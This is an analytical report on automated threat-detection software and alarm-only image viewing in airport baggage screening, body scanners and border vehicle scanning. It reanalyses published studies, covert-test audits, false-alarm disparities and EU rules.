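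Manufacturers are more confident. An article in Intersec (2023) states that Smiths Detection has tested "this concept" for several years and that the results prove it is safe and more accurate than human operators alone. "This concept" could mean alarm-only viewing or the use of such algorithms in general.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Suppose screeners without any software find 75 of the 100 threats in the example. Alarm-only viewing finds 81, which is better than having no software but worse than the 86 found when screeners use the software and see every bag. An airport that has already bought the software needs to compare alarm-only viewing with full viewing with software, because it can use the same alarms and still show screeners every bag.

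The European test that Smiths Detection's software passed in April provides evidence only about m, although the company announced that passing it "clears the way" for alarm-only screening (Smiths Detection, 2026).

The missing experiment would not be especially difficult. An airport could insert TIP threats into bags with an alarm and compare screeners' hit rates on shifts that show every image with those on shifts that show only alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 90% to 95.6%, it would need about 330 inserted threats under each procedure, assuming the answers were independent. At the usual insertion rate of about 2%, screeners would have to view about 16,500 images under each procedure.

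Answers from the same screener are not fully independent, so more would be needed, but a large airport could still collect them quickly. It could measure h_u by inserting a second set of threats into bags without an alarm on the full-viewing shifts. Airports already use the procedure, so it is a little surprising that nobody has published such figures.

### Practice and the loss of skill

Chavaillaz and colleagues cite several studies that found screeners need initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection performance, and international rules require both. This suggests that screeners could lose skill if the filter took away much of their practice. This evidence is indirect, and no study appears to have tracked screeners' performance before and after an airport began to hide images.

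How much practice screeners would lose depends on staffing. With the same number of screeners, each would see a tenth as many images. If the airport cut its screening staff by nine-tenths, each remaining screener would see as many images as before, but the software would have raised an alarm on every one.

Judging images that trigger an alarm is a separate skill. In a US government test plan for an early CT scanner for checked baggage, Maguire and Dunn noted that screeners had to learn to distinguish harmless bags that set off the alarm from real threats. Screeners who saw only these images would get a lot of practice at this, but they would get less practice searching a whole bag without a frame showing them where to start, and would see less of what passengers ordinarily pack.

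Seeing ordinary bags may help screeners detect unfamiliar weapons. Sterchi found that, when screeners changed how readily they rejected bags, those who were good at recognising everyday objects detected more novel threats. A person who knows what a hairdryer looks like from every side can more easily notice that something isn't one. Screeners might lose this knowledge if they saw fewer ordinary bags, but this is a guess, since they would still see everyday objects in the bags that set off false alarms.

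The loss of skill would do the most harm when the software breaks down and the airport returns to full viewing. Screeners would then have to search the image of every bag, perhaps after months without doing so. Regular training on complete, unmarked images and showing screeners a random sample of the bags that triggered no alarm would be sensible precautions.

Such a sample would be good practice for screeners but nearly useless for checking the software. In the example, the software leaves about 900,000 bags unflagged, and ten of them contain a threat. A 1% sample would show screeners 9,000 extra images and include, on average, one-tenth of a threat. An airport has to send known test items through the software to find out how much it misses.

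## Records from airports that use the software

Airports have used alarm-only viewing for hold baggage for years, so most suitcases reach the aircraft without anyone looking at their X-ray images. The checks come in levels. The numbering and equipment differ between airports, but the usual order is:

1. An explosive detection system (EDS) scans every bag, and bags without an alarm go straight to the aircraft.
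2. A screener views the image of each bag with an alarm and clears the bag if the cause is harmless.
3. Bags that the screener can't clear get a closer check, such as a second scan or a swab for explosive traces.
4. Staff open any bag still in doubt, often with the passenger present, or call the police.

Suppose the scanner raises an alarm on 200 of every 1,000 bags, and the screener clears 190 of those from the image. Then 800 bags travel without any human judgement, 190 travel after a screener checks the image, and ten need a closer check.

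This precedent shows that regulators will accept bags whose images nobody views and that airports can run such a system at scale. It is weaker evidence for cabin bags. Passengers can't reach their hold baggage during the flight, so the scanner mainly has to find explosives. At the checkpoint, software also has to find guns, knives and tools. When an EDS can't analyse a bag, it raises an alarm and a person sees the image, but prohibited-items software (APID) may miss an unfamiliar object and raise no alarm.

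Few people attempt bombings, so their rarity doesn't show how well the detectors work. If two people each tried to put a bomb in hold baggage, software that missed half of all bombs would still have a 25% chance of catching both.

### Newer systems for checked bags

On 1 July 2026, Maastricht Aachen Airport started using what Passenger Terminal Today describes as the world's first AI-driven screening system for hold baggage. The Smiths Detection system adds a trainable detection layer to an existing dual-energy CT scanner. Apart from this system, the company still relies on its long-established explosives algorithms for hold baggage, according to a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*.

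The companies claim greater accuracy and fewer false alarms but give no figures. Fewer false alarms would save screeners considerable work, because the system can process more than 1,800 bags an hour. At 1,800 bags an hour, a screener would get an image every 10 seconds if the false alarm rate were 20%, and every 20 seconds if it were 10%. The report doesn't specify who views the images, though under normal hold-baggage practice nobody would see images that didn't trigger an alarm.

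Smiths can also keep training the new layer on new materials and packaging, though ECAC would have to test or review each retrained version.

Another new system sends X-ray images of checked bags to the United States while the passengers are in the air. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers review the images, and the bags they clear go directly to a connecting flight, so passengers don't have to collect them and check them in again. CBP can still refer a bag or its owner for inspection. The system began operating in April 2025 on American Airlines' Sydney to Los Angeles route, according to the National Law Review. By August 2026, it also covered flights from London to Atlanta and from Seoul to Atlanta, Detroit and Minneapolis–St Paul, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026), the government laboratory that helped build it. PNNL also lists Korean Air, Virgin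 Atlantic and Delta as partners.

Officers still screen the bags in this system, and the automated part appears to be the transfer of images. AviationPros' *Incheon Launches First Cross-Border Remote Baggage Screening System with U.S. Customs* (2026) calls the link from Seoul's main airport "fully automated" but also says that CBP screens the bags remotely. PNNL's *International Remote Baggage Screening* likewise describes officers from CBP and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reviewing CT images. Neither account suggests that software clears bags by itself. The review takes place after take-off, so it can't protect the flight carrying the bag.

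### Cabin baggage in Germany and the Netherlands

Frankfurt Airport has the largest reported installation for cabin bags. In January 2026, its operator, Fraport, announced that APID software was in use on more than 50 Smiths Detection CT scanners across all terminals, according to Passenger Terminal Today. The German Interior Ministry had set the certification requirements.

The reports describe software that helps staff evaluate images, while staff make the final decision. This suggests that screeners still see every bag, but the description could also fit alarm-only viewing, where staff see and decide on only the bags that trigger an alarm. Smiths also promotes alarm-only viewing. In a&s Adria's article, a company manager describes bags without an alarm moving through the checkpoint with no manual inspection.

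The announcement includes no detection figures. Even a shorter queue would be hard to attribute to the software, because Fraport has also invested about €50 million in new lanes and CT scanners since it took over managing the checks.

The Netherlands approved the Smiths product in October 2024, as Bielby (2024) reported in *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection’s automated detection algorithm*. Approval allows airports to use a product but doesn't show that any of them do. Future Travel Experience's *Fraport deploys intelligent AI-powered technology for monitoring at aviation security checkpoints* (2026) calls Frankfurt the first airport in Europe to deploy APID software. If that is right, no Dutch airport had put the approved software into regular use in the 15 months after the first approval.

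Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had been exploring the idea since 2023 with the American company Pangiam, whose platform, Project Dartmouth, can run detection algorithms from several developers side by side. Schiphol said the technology could support employees and speed up the process in the future. Passenger Terminal Today later reported that more trials could go ahead, but that further progress depended on a successful pilot and compliance with EU rules. Public reports don't make clear which Dutch airports, if any, now use APID software on cabin bags or withhold images from screeners.

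### Demonstrations and installations in the United States

TSA came closest to a public trial of alarm-only viewing at Nashville in 2026. SeeTrue (2026) announced in June that TSA and a government laboratory had demonstrated its alarm-only software there as part of a "field operational assessment". The laboratory selected the product for evaluation in May 2023, and an earlier demonstration took place at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas.

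The company doesn't report a hit rate, a false alarm rate or the number of bags. It also doesn't say whether officers viewed the images that raised no alarm as a precaution. If they did, TSA may already have the data to compare alarm-only viewing with full viewing, a comparison no published experiment provides. Otherwise, the assessment could measure speed and workload but little of what the software missed.

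SeeTrue's other American installations seem to assist screeners without withholding any images. The company says its software shows results on the scanner's operator display, and it doesn't mention alarm-only viewing. The installations were in lanes for TSA PreCheck, a programme for travellers whom the government has vetted in advance. The first was at Indianapolis during the Indianapolis 500 motor race, and others followed at airports serving host cities of the 2026 football World Cup. Vetted travellers may carry different things from other passengers, so results from these lanes might not apply elsewhere.

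The public evidence for these cabin deployments consists mostly of announcements by companies and airports. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) summarises an independent study which found that suppliers across the industry make strong claims that outsiders have had difficulty verifying. The study recommends a shared European library of images for training and testing, and regular advice from firearms-trafficking specialists so that the tests keep up with the weapons customs officers seize.

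### People and software on 33,819 bags

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few published comparisons of detection software with real checkpoint decisions. The researchers took 33,819 X-ray images from hub-airport checkpoints, along with the decisions that more than 100 screeners had made at the time. They then ran their own detection software on the same images and asked one security expert to judge which decisions were correct. The researchers work for an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security and a Beijing technology company.

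| | Both flagged the image | Only people did | Only software did | Neither did | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bag to be stopped | 7,448 | 339 | 840 | No figure | 8,627 |
| Harmless bag | 479 | 745 | 4,473 | 19,495 | 25,192 |

People caught 7,787 of the 8,627 bags that they should have stopped, or 90.3%, and the software caught 8,288, or 96.1%. But the software also flagged 19.7% of the harmless bags, while people flagged only 4.9%. (The paper gives "false alarm rates" of 37.4% and 13.6%, but these are shares of all rejected images, not of harmless ones.)

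The software's higher hit rate therefore came mostly from a lower threshold for raising an alarm, not from a better ability to tell the bags apart. Its sensitivity (d′) is about 2.6, compared with 3.0 for the people. On d_a, another measure of sensitivity, both score about 2.8 with a slope of 0.6, but researchers estimated that slope for human screeners, so it may not fit the software.

The hit rate also mainly reflects power banks, which accounted for 82% of the images that people rejected and 85% of those that the software flagged. Airlines generally allow power banks in the cabin within limits, so many of these rejections probably led to a check of the battery's capacity, not to the discovery of a weapon. People rejected 144 images for rare items, a group that includes knives, tools and mercury. The software's list of detections has no entry for this group. It might still have flagged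 some of those bags because they also contained a power bank, but the 96.1% hit rate is weak evidence of how well it would find a knife.

### Items that both missed

The table has no figure for items that both people and software missed. Huang and colleagues count all 19,495 images that both cleared as correct decisions. If that is right, people caught 89.9% of the items that the software flagged and 100% of those that it missed. That would be very surprising, because objects that are hard for software to recognise are often hard for people too.

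A method that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives an idea of the missing number. If people and software make their mistakes independently, then

both missed ≈ (only people caught × only software caught) / both caught

or 339 × 840 / 7,448, which is about 38. If the two tend to miss the same items, the true number is higher. With 38 expected, finding none by chance would be practically impossible.

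The paper doesn't explain how the expert checked the images that both the screeners and the software had cleared. Perhaps the expert looked only at images that one or the other had flagged, or looked at every image and missed the same items they did. The paper doesn't report that anyone opened the bags. Adding 38 items would lower the two hit rates by only about half a percentage point, but it would undermine the paper's claim that people and software together reached 100%.

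### Recalculating alarm-only viewing

Huang and colleagues used the recorded decisions to work out how two procedures would have performed. "Reject-priority" corresponds to automatic referral, with people judging the images the software didn't flag. "Clear-priority" corresponds to alarm-only viewing.

For alarm-only viewing, the paper reports that 8,288 items would have been stopped. This assumes that screeners confirm every correct alarm, yet the same screeners had cleared 840 of those bags when they saw them at the checkpoint. With their recorded decisions, alarm-only viewing stops only 7,448 items:

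| Procedure | Items stopped, of 8,627 | Harmless bags stopped, of 25,192 | Images a person views |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People alone | 7,787 (90.3%) | 1,224 | 33,819 |
| Alarm-only viewing, as published | 8,288 (96.1%) | 479 | 13,240 |
| Alarm-only viewing, from recorded decisions | 7,448 (86.3%) | 479 | 13,240 |
| Automatic referral, people judge the rest | 8,627 (100%) | 5,697 | 20,579 |

Based on the recorded decisions, the filter would have lowered detection from 90.3% to 86.3% and cut both the number of images and needless rejections by 61%. To keep detection at 90.3%, screeners would have had to catch 94.0% of the flagged items instead of 89.9%. They might have done so, because the alarm would have pointed them to the object and about 63% of the images would have contained an item, compared with 26% before. But nobody in the study worked under either procedure, so it doesn't show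 how screeners respond to alarms.

The paper's time savings also need correcting. Its average of 6.0 seconds per image for alarm-only viewing counts an image twice if both the software and a person judged it. Dividing the same total time by the number of bags gives 8.4 seconds. The 21.2-second figure for people alone is the checkpoint's running time divided by the number of images, so it probably includes waiting between bags.

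Huang and colleagues recommend automatic referral for airports and border checkpoints. They suggest alarm-only viewing for parcels and for urban railways at peak times, but warn that it could lead screeners to rely too much on the software and overlook rare items. In these data, however, automatic referral would require staff to stop 42% of all bags.

### Four months of screening records

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes a field study of longer screening sessions, with records of 436,512 images from 2,376 sessions at one international airport. The study tested working time, not detection software, but its records indicate what an airport can learn from its own logs.

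The researchers randomly assigned screeners to sessions of either the usual 20 minutes or up to an hour, and analysed only the screeners who completed at least eight sessions. Screeners had up to 20 seconds per image, and the researchers measured hit rates using threat image projection (TIP).

| | Longer sessions | Usual sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
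| Hit rate on TIP images | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags rejected | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of the differences in the last three rows was statistically significant. But the study had so few screeners, and their hit rates varied so widely, that a real loss of about four percentage points could have gone undetected.

Within the longer sessions, screeners worked faster and rejected fewer bags as time went on. Their hit rate also fell, but only at high workload, which applied to about 15% of the images. Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as workload, time on task, time of day and date combined. Most screeners considered sessions of about 30 minutes ideal, and Buser and colleagues suggest extending the limit on session length to 30 or 40 minutes.

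The study also helps estimate how much a lighter workload might help under alarm-only viewing. A workload one standard deviation below average was associated with a hit rate about 1.5 points higher. This is well short of the 5.6 points needed in the earlier break-even example, although a filter could reduce the workload by much more than one standard deviation. The relationship may overstate the benefit, because the researchers measured workload by the number of images a screener had judged per minute, so someone who rushed would have had both a high workload and more misses.

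TIP records become harder to interpret over the years. The same thesis analyses 1.2 million TIP images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. In the first half-year, 92 TIP images per screener were enough to compare people with moderate reliability, but in the last, 205 were needed. The average hit rate had risen, and the screeners' hit rates had become more alike. The screeners may have learned the stored images, so the researchers recommend replacing some images regularly, for example 10% a year. An airport whose TIP hit rate rises after it installs detection software would need to rule out that screeners had learned the images before crediting the software.

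### Opening a random sample of cleared bags

Screeners in the field study cleared about 88% of the bags. The logs record these decisions but not what the bags contained, so the researchers couldn't calculate a false alarm rate for the rejected bags. An airport could calculate it by recording the result of every hand search. Prohibited items that screeners missed are harder to count because nobody searches the cleared bags.

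Suppose an airport finds 900 pocket knives in a month. Its hit rate is 90% if it missed 100 others and 50% if it missed 900, but its operating records would be identical in both cases. Finding more knives after introducing new software wouldn't show that the hit rate had risen, since passengers might have packed more of them.

Random re-inspection would provide the missing number. A computer selects some of the cleared bags, and staff open them before they return to the passengers. The share of these bags that contain a prohibited item, multiplied by the number of cleared bags, gives an estimate of how many items got through:

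hit rate ≈ found / (found + cleared × share of the sample with an item)

For example, suppose 10,000 of a million cabin bags contain a forgotten pocket knife. The software flags 90% of the knives and 10% of the harmless bags, and screeners find every flagged knife. About 892,000 bags then pass without an alarm, and 1,000 of them contain a knife. If staff open 10,000 of these bags and find 11 knives, the software's estimated hit rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 95%. At three minutes a bag, the checks take 500 hours, which a large airport could spread over several months.

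Staff have to open the bags, because a second look at the same image may repeat the first mistake. They also have to choose the bags at random, because picking those that look suspicious would exaggerate the number of prohibited items missed. An airport can still open more of the doubtful bags if it corrects for this afterwards. For instance, it could open one in 20 of the bags that came just below the alarm threshold and one in 200 of the rest. A knife found in the first group would then count as 20 missed knives, and one found in the second as 200.

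The Chinese comparison could have included the same check. If people and software had both missed about 38 items, opening 2,000 of the 19,495 bags that both had cleared would have turned up about four of them.

Bombs are too rare for this method. If none turned up in 10,000 bags, there could still be about 270 among the 892,000 that passed without an alarm, far more than anyone expects. Airports therefore have to rely on known test items, such as those inspectors use in covert tests.

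## Government audits and covert tests at airports and borders

In a covert test, an investigator poses as a passenger and tries to carry a simulated weapon or explosive through a working checkpoint. The officers on duty don't know about the test, so their workload and the rarity of threats are the same as on any other day. Threat image projection (TIP) also works under these conditions, but it only tests how a screener judges an image, while a covert test also covers the scanner, the rules and the bag search.

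This breadth makes the result hard to interpret, because an item can get through if any one step fails. Suppose the scanner shows the item clearly in 90% of attempts, the screener rejects 80% of those images, and the officer who opens the bag finds 70% of the items. The checkpoint then stops about 50% of the items (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). A checkpoint with the same scanner, flawless searches and screeners who reject only 56% of the images would stop the same share but need a different remedy. An item can also get through when the equipment works and everyone follows the rules, if the rules require too little after an alarm.

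To find out why a test item was missed, investigators have to save the image and the alarm record and note what each officer did. They could then show the image to other screeners. If most of them spotted the item, the image was good enough and something else caused the miss.

The failure rate also depends on which items investigators choose. If they pick items they expect to be hard to detect, a 50% failure rate doesn't mean that half of all weapons get through.

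### What the United States has published

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) runs covert tests of TSA screening. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the tests that TSA runs on itself.

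The best-known result comes from a leak. According to a later Good Morning America report, ABC News reported in 2015 that TSA had failed 95% of the time to stop DHS teams carrying weapons or explosive materials. The government has never published the figure. That November, DHS OIG (2015) testified to Congress that the Secretary of Homeland Security had summoned TSA's leaders within 24 hours of receiving preliminary results. TSA later opened a training academy for its officers.

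Two years later, investigators tested 20 airports of different sizes. The public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), reports weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures but gives no failure rate. International Airport Review repeats a figure of about 80% from an unnamed source who spoke to ABC.

Even if both leaked figures are correct, they are weak evidence that screening improved. With 20 attempts each year, they would mean 19 failures and then 16, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The tests may also have differed in difficulty. The 2015 testimony describes a 2011 test series, on an earlier generation of body scanners, as "far broader" than the latest one.

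In later testimony, DHS OIG (2019) attributed the 2017 results collectively to "human-, technology-, and procedural-based failures". The public summaries don't show how much each type of failure contributed, and they don't separate detection software or the display from the rest of the equipment. An airport therefore can't use these tests to decide whether to spend money on better software or on training.

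The missing breakdown matters most for checked bags, because screeners there normally see only images that triggered an alarm. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again found weaknesses in screener performance, procedures and equipment, and made three recommendations. The investigators presumably know how many test bags raised no alarm and how many a screener cleared despite one. If published, those two numbers would be the best public evidence of how alarm-only viewing fails in practice, but the detailed results are classified or restricted.

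### What happened after the tests

TSA has often been slow to fix known weaknesses. By June 2019, it had closed one of the eight recommendations from the 2017 tests. TSA's own inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities since 2015 to a process meant to fix them, but none had been formally resolved by September 2018, according to Defense Daily. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) attributes this partly to a lack of deadlines and milestones.

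In 2016, GAO questioned the reliability of TSA's covert test results. By then, TSA had hired a contractor to run independent validation tests, but it didn't track whether airports carried out the national recommendations that came from the covert tests.

TSA planned to spend more than $1.2 billion on computed tomography (CT) systems for checkpoints, but the inspector general warned in an audit that over $700 million of future spending might go to systems that never fully met operational needs, HSToday reported. By 2024, according to GAO, TSA had begun to review how its screening technology performs after deployment, which laboratory tests before purchase can't show.

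The latest covert tests led to a dispute over who could read the results. The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, DHS had restricted a key finding, classified as Top Secret, to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. TSA's formal response was due within 90 days but had not arrived by March 2026.

Then-Secretary Kristi Noem had told lawmakers that the department had already implemented all the recommendations. Inspector General Joseph Cuffari wrote on 4 March that his office had received no evidence of this. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley said GAO could not obtain the report or reach TSA staff for its own review.

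The good reasons for keeping the details of a security weakness from the public don't apply to the agency that has to repair it.

### Body scanners and the generic figure

Body scanners are the longest-running case of officers acting on software alarms without seeing the underlying image. Today's machines use millimetre waves instead of X-rays. These waves pass through clothing and reflect off the body and objects. Software analyses the reflections, and if it finds a possible threat, the display marks the area on a generic human figure.

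Privacy was the reason for this design. Early scanners produced a revealing image of each passenger's body, and an officer in a separate room examined it. After the public objected, Congress passed a law in 2012 requiring software to replace this image with a figure that looks the same for everyone.

The arrangement combines alarm-only viewing with automatic referral, so no officer judges an image of the passenger. The officer sees a mark on the head of a generic figure and can't tell whether a weapon or a braid caused it, whereas a screener who sees a red frame around a hairdryer in a bag can recognise the object. The officer therefore has to pat the passenger down and sometimes also test for traces of explosives.

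### Who gets the false alarms

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2022) investigated whether some travellers are sent for extra screening more often than others. Its auditors visited four airports, held 12 discussion groups with officers and interviewed seven organisations that represent travellers. In every group, officers had seen screening machines alarm frequently on transgender passengers, religious headwear or coarse hair. The organisations described similar problems.

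| Travellers | Reported problem |
|---|---|
| Transgender passengers | Alarms at the chest or groin, depending on anatomy and on whether the officer pressed the button for a man or a woman |
| Sikhs and others with religious headwear | Alarms caused by turbans and similar headwear |
| People with coarse hair or heavy braids, including many Black women | Hair that the scanner can't screen adequately |
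| People with prostheses | Alarms caused by the device |
| People who can't hold the required position | Other screening, sometimes with a long wait for an officer of the same gender to do a pat-down |

Business Insider had already covered a press investigation into false alarms on afros, braids and dreadlocks, which also cited an earlier GAO finding that false alarm rates were higher for obese passengers.

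Some officers told GAO that these referrals weren't discrimination, because the machine flags anything that departs from its standard as a potential threat, whoever the passenger is. Baggy clothes and sequins can also trigger alarms. This is a fair defence of individual officers, who have to resolve every alarm, but a poor one of the system, because software that applies one standard to everyone can still make far more errors on people whose hair or bodies fit it badly.

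A passenger can leave a sequinned top at home for the next flight but may be unable or unwilling to travel without a turban or a prosthesis. A Sikh Coalition representative told Congress that Sikhs were virtually guaranteed additional screening, and that other passengers who repeatedly see this come to regard Sikhs as a threat.

It is not known how much larger the risk is for each group. GAO relied on observations from people at four airports and from organisations with an interest in the issue, and it cautions that these can't be generalised. TSA did not collect data from all airports on the number of alarms, where on the body they occurred or whom they affected. Officials cited limited resources, privacy and doubts about data quality.

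Privacy is an obstacle because officers would have to record passengers' characteristics, such as religion or gender identity. TSA could avoid much of this problem by testing the scanners on volunteers who differ in hair, headwear and body shape, and comparing the false alarm rates.

### New software for the scanners

In spring 2022, DHS announced changes to reduce false alarms on transgender travellers (*TSA aims to reduce false security alarm rate for transgender passengers*, Security Magazine, 2022). That June, TSA clarified that officers may repeat a scan with the other gender button if an alarm occurs in a sensitive area and the passenger discloses their gender. New software then removed the need for separate buttons, and TSA finished installing it at about 340 airports in June 2023.

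GAO reported that roughly 27% of passengers received a pat-down with the new software at about 20 airports that TSA sampled in May and June 2023, down from about 52% in the previous year's assessment. Most pat-downs must still find nothing. If one passenger in 1,000 carried a prohibited item on the body, at least 269 of every 270 pat-downs would turn out to be unnecessary.

Factors other than the software also affect the two figures. The sample of airports changes from year to year, and some pat-downs follow random selection or a passenger's request. TSA also intended the update to raise the detection rate, but no published detection rate shows that it did, so a higher alarm threshold could explain part of the drop.

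The average also can't show whether the burden became more equal. Suppose pat-downs fell from 50% to 25% for most passengers but stayed at 80% for those with turbans. The overall rate would fall sharply, but the gap between the groups would widen.

GAO closed its recommendation to collect more data after TSA provided these figures and introduced a form that records how long screening takes and whether the passenger has a disability. But as of August 2024, TSA had not yet shown that it had used such data to check whether its practices followed its own rules on discrimination. It planned to analyse how often passengers trigger alarms, how many alarms are false and what causes them.

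### X-raying a whole truck

CBP scans baggage and parcels, but its largest machines scan entire cars, trucks and rail containers. The beam has to pass through the vehicle as well as its contents, and dense cargo requires much higher energy than a suitcase does. Higher energy means a higher radiation dose, so people generally have to leave a vehicle before a high-energy scan. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) describes newer portals that scan a truck's cab at low energy with the driver inside, then change the energy for the trailer.

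Many of the machines also record backscatter, X-rays that bounce off the vehicle to a detector on the same side as the source. Backscatter shows organic material such as drugs more clearly, while the X-rays that pass through the vehicle show dense objects better, so officers often use both images.

Airport screeners search for particular kinds of object, such as knives and bombs, while border officers look for any anomaly that might indicate contraband or a hidden person.

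Until recently, CBP did most of these scans at secondary inspection, after an officer had interviewed the driver and become suspicious. Since 2020, it has been installing portals in front of the inspection booths. As a vehicle drives through, an officer at a command centre reviews the image and reports the result to the booth. Drivers may choose a lane without a scanner.

CBP reported these scanning rates at the border with Mexico:

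| Period | Passenger vehicles scanned | Commercial vehicles scanned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fiscal year 2020 | 2% | 16% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 8% | 27% |
| February 2025 | 9% | 32% |

Congress told CBP to draw up a plan for scanning all vehicles and rail freight at land crossings by 2027. By February 2025, 52 of the 153 new systems that CBP planned to install were fully operational, and CBP estimated that full scanning would require 434 systems. GAO also found that the plan left out nine crossings that handle nearly 40% of passenger vehicles at the southwest border.

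### Images without enough people to review them

More portals produce more images for officers to review. In fiscal year 2024, 98.4 million passenger vehicles and 13 million commercial vehicles entered the United States by land. If each image took one minute to review, scanning every vehicle would require about 1.9 million hours of review a year, the full-time work of roughly 1,000 officers. GAO found that all four field offices with the new portals sometimes lacked the staff to use them fully. At one crossing, some truck scanners were idle when the auditors visited.

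Scanning every vehicle also makes contraband rarer among the images, because portals scan vehicles before the interview, whereas officers at secondary inspection scan vehicles that have already aroused suspicion. Alarm-only viewing has the opposite effect, making contraband more common among the images screeners see. Research on rare targets suggests that officers reviewing portal images may become less willing to report an anomaly and miss a larger share of the contraband.

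In the available figures, seizures are rare compared with referrals. Portal scans led to almost 28,000 referrals of passenger vehicles and over 15,000 of commercial vehicles in fiscal year 2024. From May 2024 to May 2025, the passenger portals contributed to 48 seizures and the commercial portals to 34, or about one seizure per 580 passenger referrals and one per 440 commercial referrals.

These ratios are rough estimates of the positive predictive value (PPV), because the two periods overlap only partly. Also, a referral without a seizure may have revealed another violation, or the search may have missed something.

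GAO's most serious finding concerns the way CBP measures success. In 2015, CBP set three key measures for the scanners:

- The systems should be available for use 95% of the time. In fiscal year 2024 the average was 90%, and only 51% of individual systems reached the target.
- Officers should inspect all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containerised cargo. CBP has never clearly defined "high-risk".
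- CBP should "maintain 100 percent inspection" of targeted containers, cargo and international mail. Officials told GAO that they didn't know what this meant.

None of the three measures tracks how often officers overlook contraband in an image, so CBP could meet them all even if officers missed every item, provided the machines always worked. GAO recommended that CBP define its measures and report the results, and DHS agreed.

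### Software that looks for anomalies

Defense Daily's *CBP to Host Industry Day for NII Anomaly Detection Algorithms* describes CBP's request to industry for algorithms that would find anomalies in scans of cars and cargo, speed up processing and reduce manual work. In 2023, CBP awarded three contracts to develop such algorithms and one for an independent review. It planned to give developers about a million images of trucks and cars, according to FedScoop.

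One planned algorithm would judge whether a truck or trailer is empty. This seems a sensible place to start, because the question has a clear answer that an officer can easily check. Finding an anomaly in a loaded trailer is much harder, because legitimate cargo varies widely.

With CBP's older viewing systems, each manufacturer's scanner needs its own software, and officers can't attach their decisions to the images. CBP therefore can't easily match an image with the decision and the result of the search. Developers need these matched records to train an algorithm, and auditors need them to estimate its errors. CBP is seeking a common viewer to fix this, along with a platform that would let officers review images remotely.

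The public can follow some of this through the department's inventory of AI uses. Federal agencies must publish these inventories as far as practicable, and *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) summarizes each unclassified, non-sensitive use. The inventory now distinguishes uses with approval and funding from those that were only ideas or research (DHS, 2024). This distinction matters for anomaly detection because in September 2025 GAO described CBP's work as an early evaluation, not as software that officers rely on.

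DHS's AI inventory contains little evidence on how well the tools work. Only 16% of the AI uses that DHS obtained from contractors came with performance information, according to *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, an article from the Washington think tank New America.

In the inventory, DHS also classified 39 uses as affecting people's safety or rights. The law and policy site Just Security argues that DHS applied this category too narrowly and often left out tools because a human reviews their output. If human review is grounds for exclusion, software that marks anomalies for an officer could fall outside the category even if its false alarms led to thousands of searches. The experiments with airport screeners give reason to doubt that human review is enough, since screeners ignored many true alarms and cleared bombs the software had left unmarked.

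### The cost of an error

A further check is worthwhile if the harm from a missed load, multiplied by the positive predictive value (the share of referrals that lead to a seizure), exceeds the cost of the check. At one seizure per 580 referrals, the harm has to be more than 580 times the cost of inspecting a car.

Most items missed at airports are probably things like pocket knives that passengers forgot they were carrying, but one missed bomb could destroy an aircraft, and nobody can correct the mistake after take-off. It therefore makes sense to accept many more false alarms for explosives than for small tools.

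The harm from drugs missed at a border grows with the quantity and adds up across vehicles. Seizures linked to passenger portals averaged about 23 kilograms of drugs, and those linked to commercial portals about 276 kilograms. By weight alone, missing the drugs in a truck does about 12 times as much harm as missing them in a car.

False alarms can take a lot of work to resolve at the border too. Opening a cabin bag takes a few minutes, whereas a full vehicle inspection may involve unloading the cargo, dismantling parts of the vehicle or drilling into it. Officers reduce this work by first using dogs, density meters and small cameras to narrow down the location. A false alarm from a body scanner takes less time to resolve, but it leads to a physical search of the passenger, and some passengers are searched this way on almost every trip.

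The biggest difference is that airports scan every bag, while most vehicles cross the border without a scan. Suppose CBP scans 9% of cars at random and officers recognise 80% of the drug loads in the images. Scanning then finds about seven of every 100 loads. If officers recognised 90%, it would find about eight. Doubling the number of scans would find about 13, even if recognition fell to 70%. Officers actually select many vehicles by risk, so scanning finds a larger share, but more scans would still help more than better recognition.

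Alarm-only viewing could therefore make more sense at a border than at an airport. If it freed officers to scan vehicles that would otherwise cross without any image, it could produce more finds overall despite missing some loads. This works only where viewing time limits how many vehicles are scanned. GAO also found outages, construction delays and crossings with no room for a portal, which image software can't fix.

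## Legal duties and liability

In the European Union, an airport may let software clear a cabin bag without anyone viewing its X-ray image. This permission predates today's prohibited-items software (APID). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which sets detailed airport security rules, originally required that a screener view each image or that "auto clear software" analyse it. The wording was unchanged in the January 2023 version on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database, and it covered both ordinary X-ray machines and explosive detection systems (EDS).

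The amendment that took effect in April 2023 made the rules stricter. Software may now take the screener's place only on EDS equipment, where the European Commission requires the image to be "viewed by the screener or analysed by" APID software. Screeners also lost much of their power to dismiss explosives alarms, which they could previously resolve to their own satisfaction.

| Equipment | Who examines the image | What happens after an alarm |
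|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-ray | Screener | No automatic alarm required |
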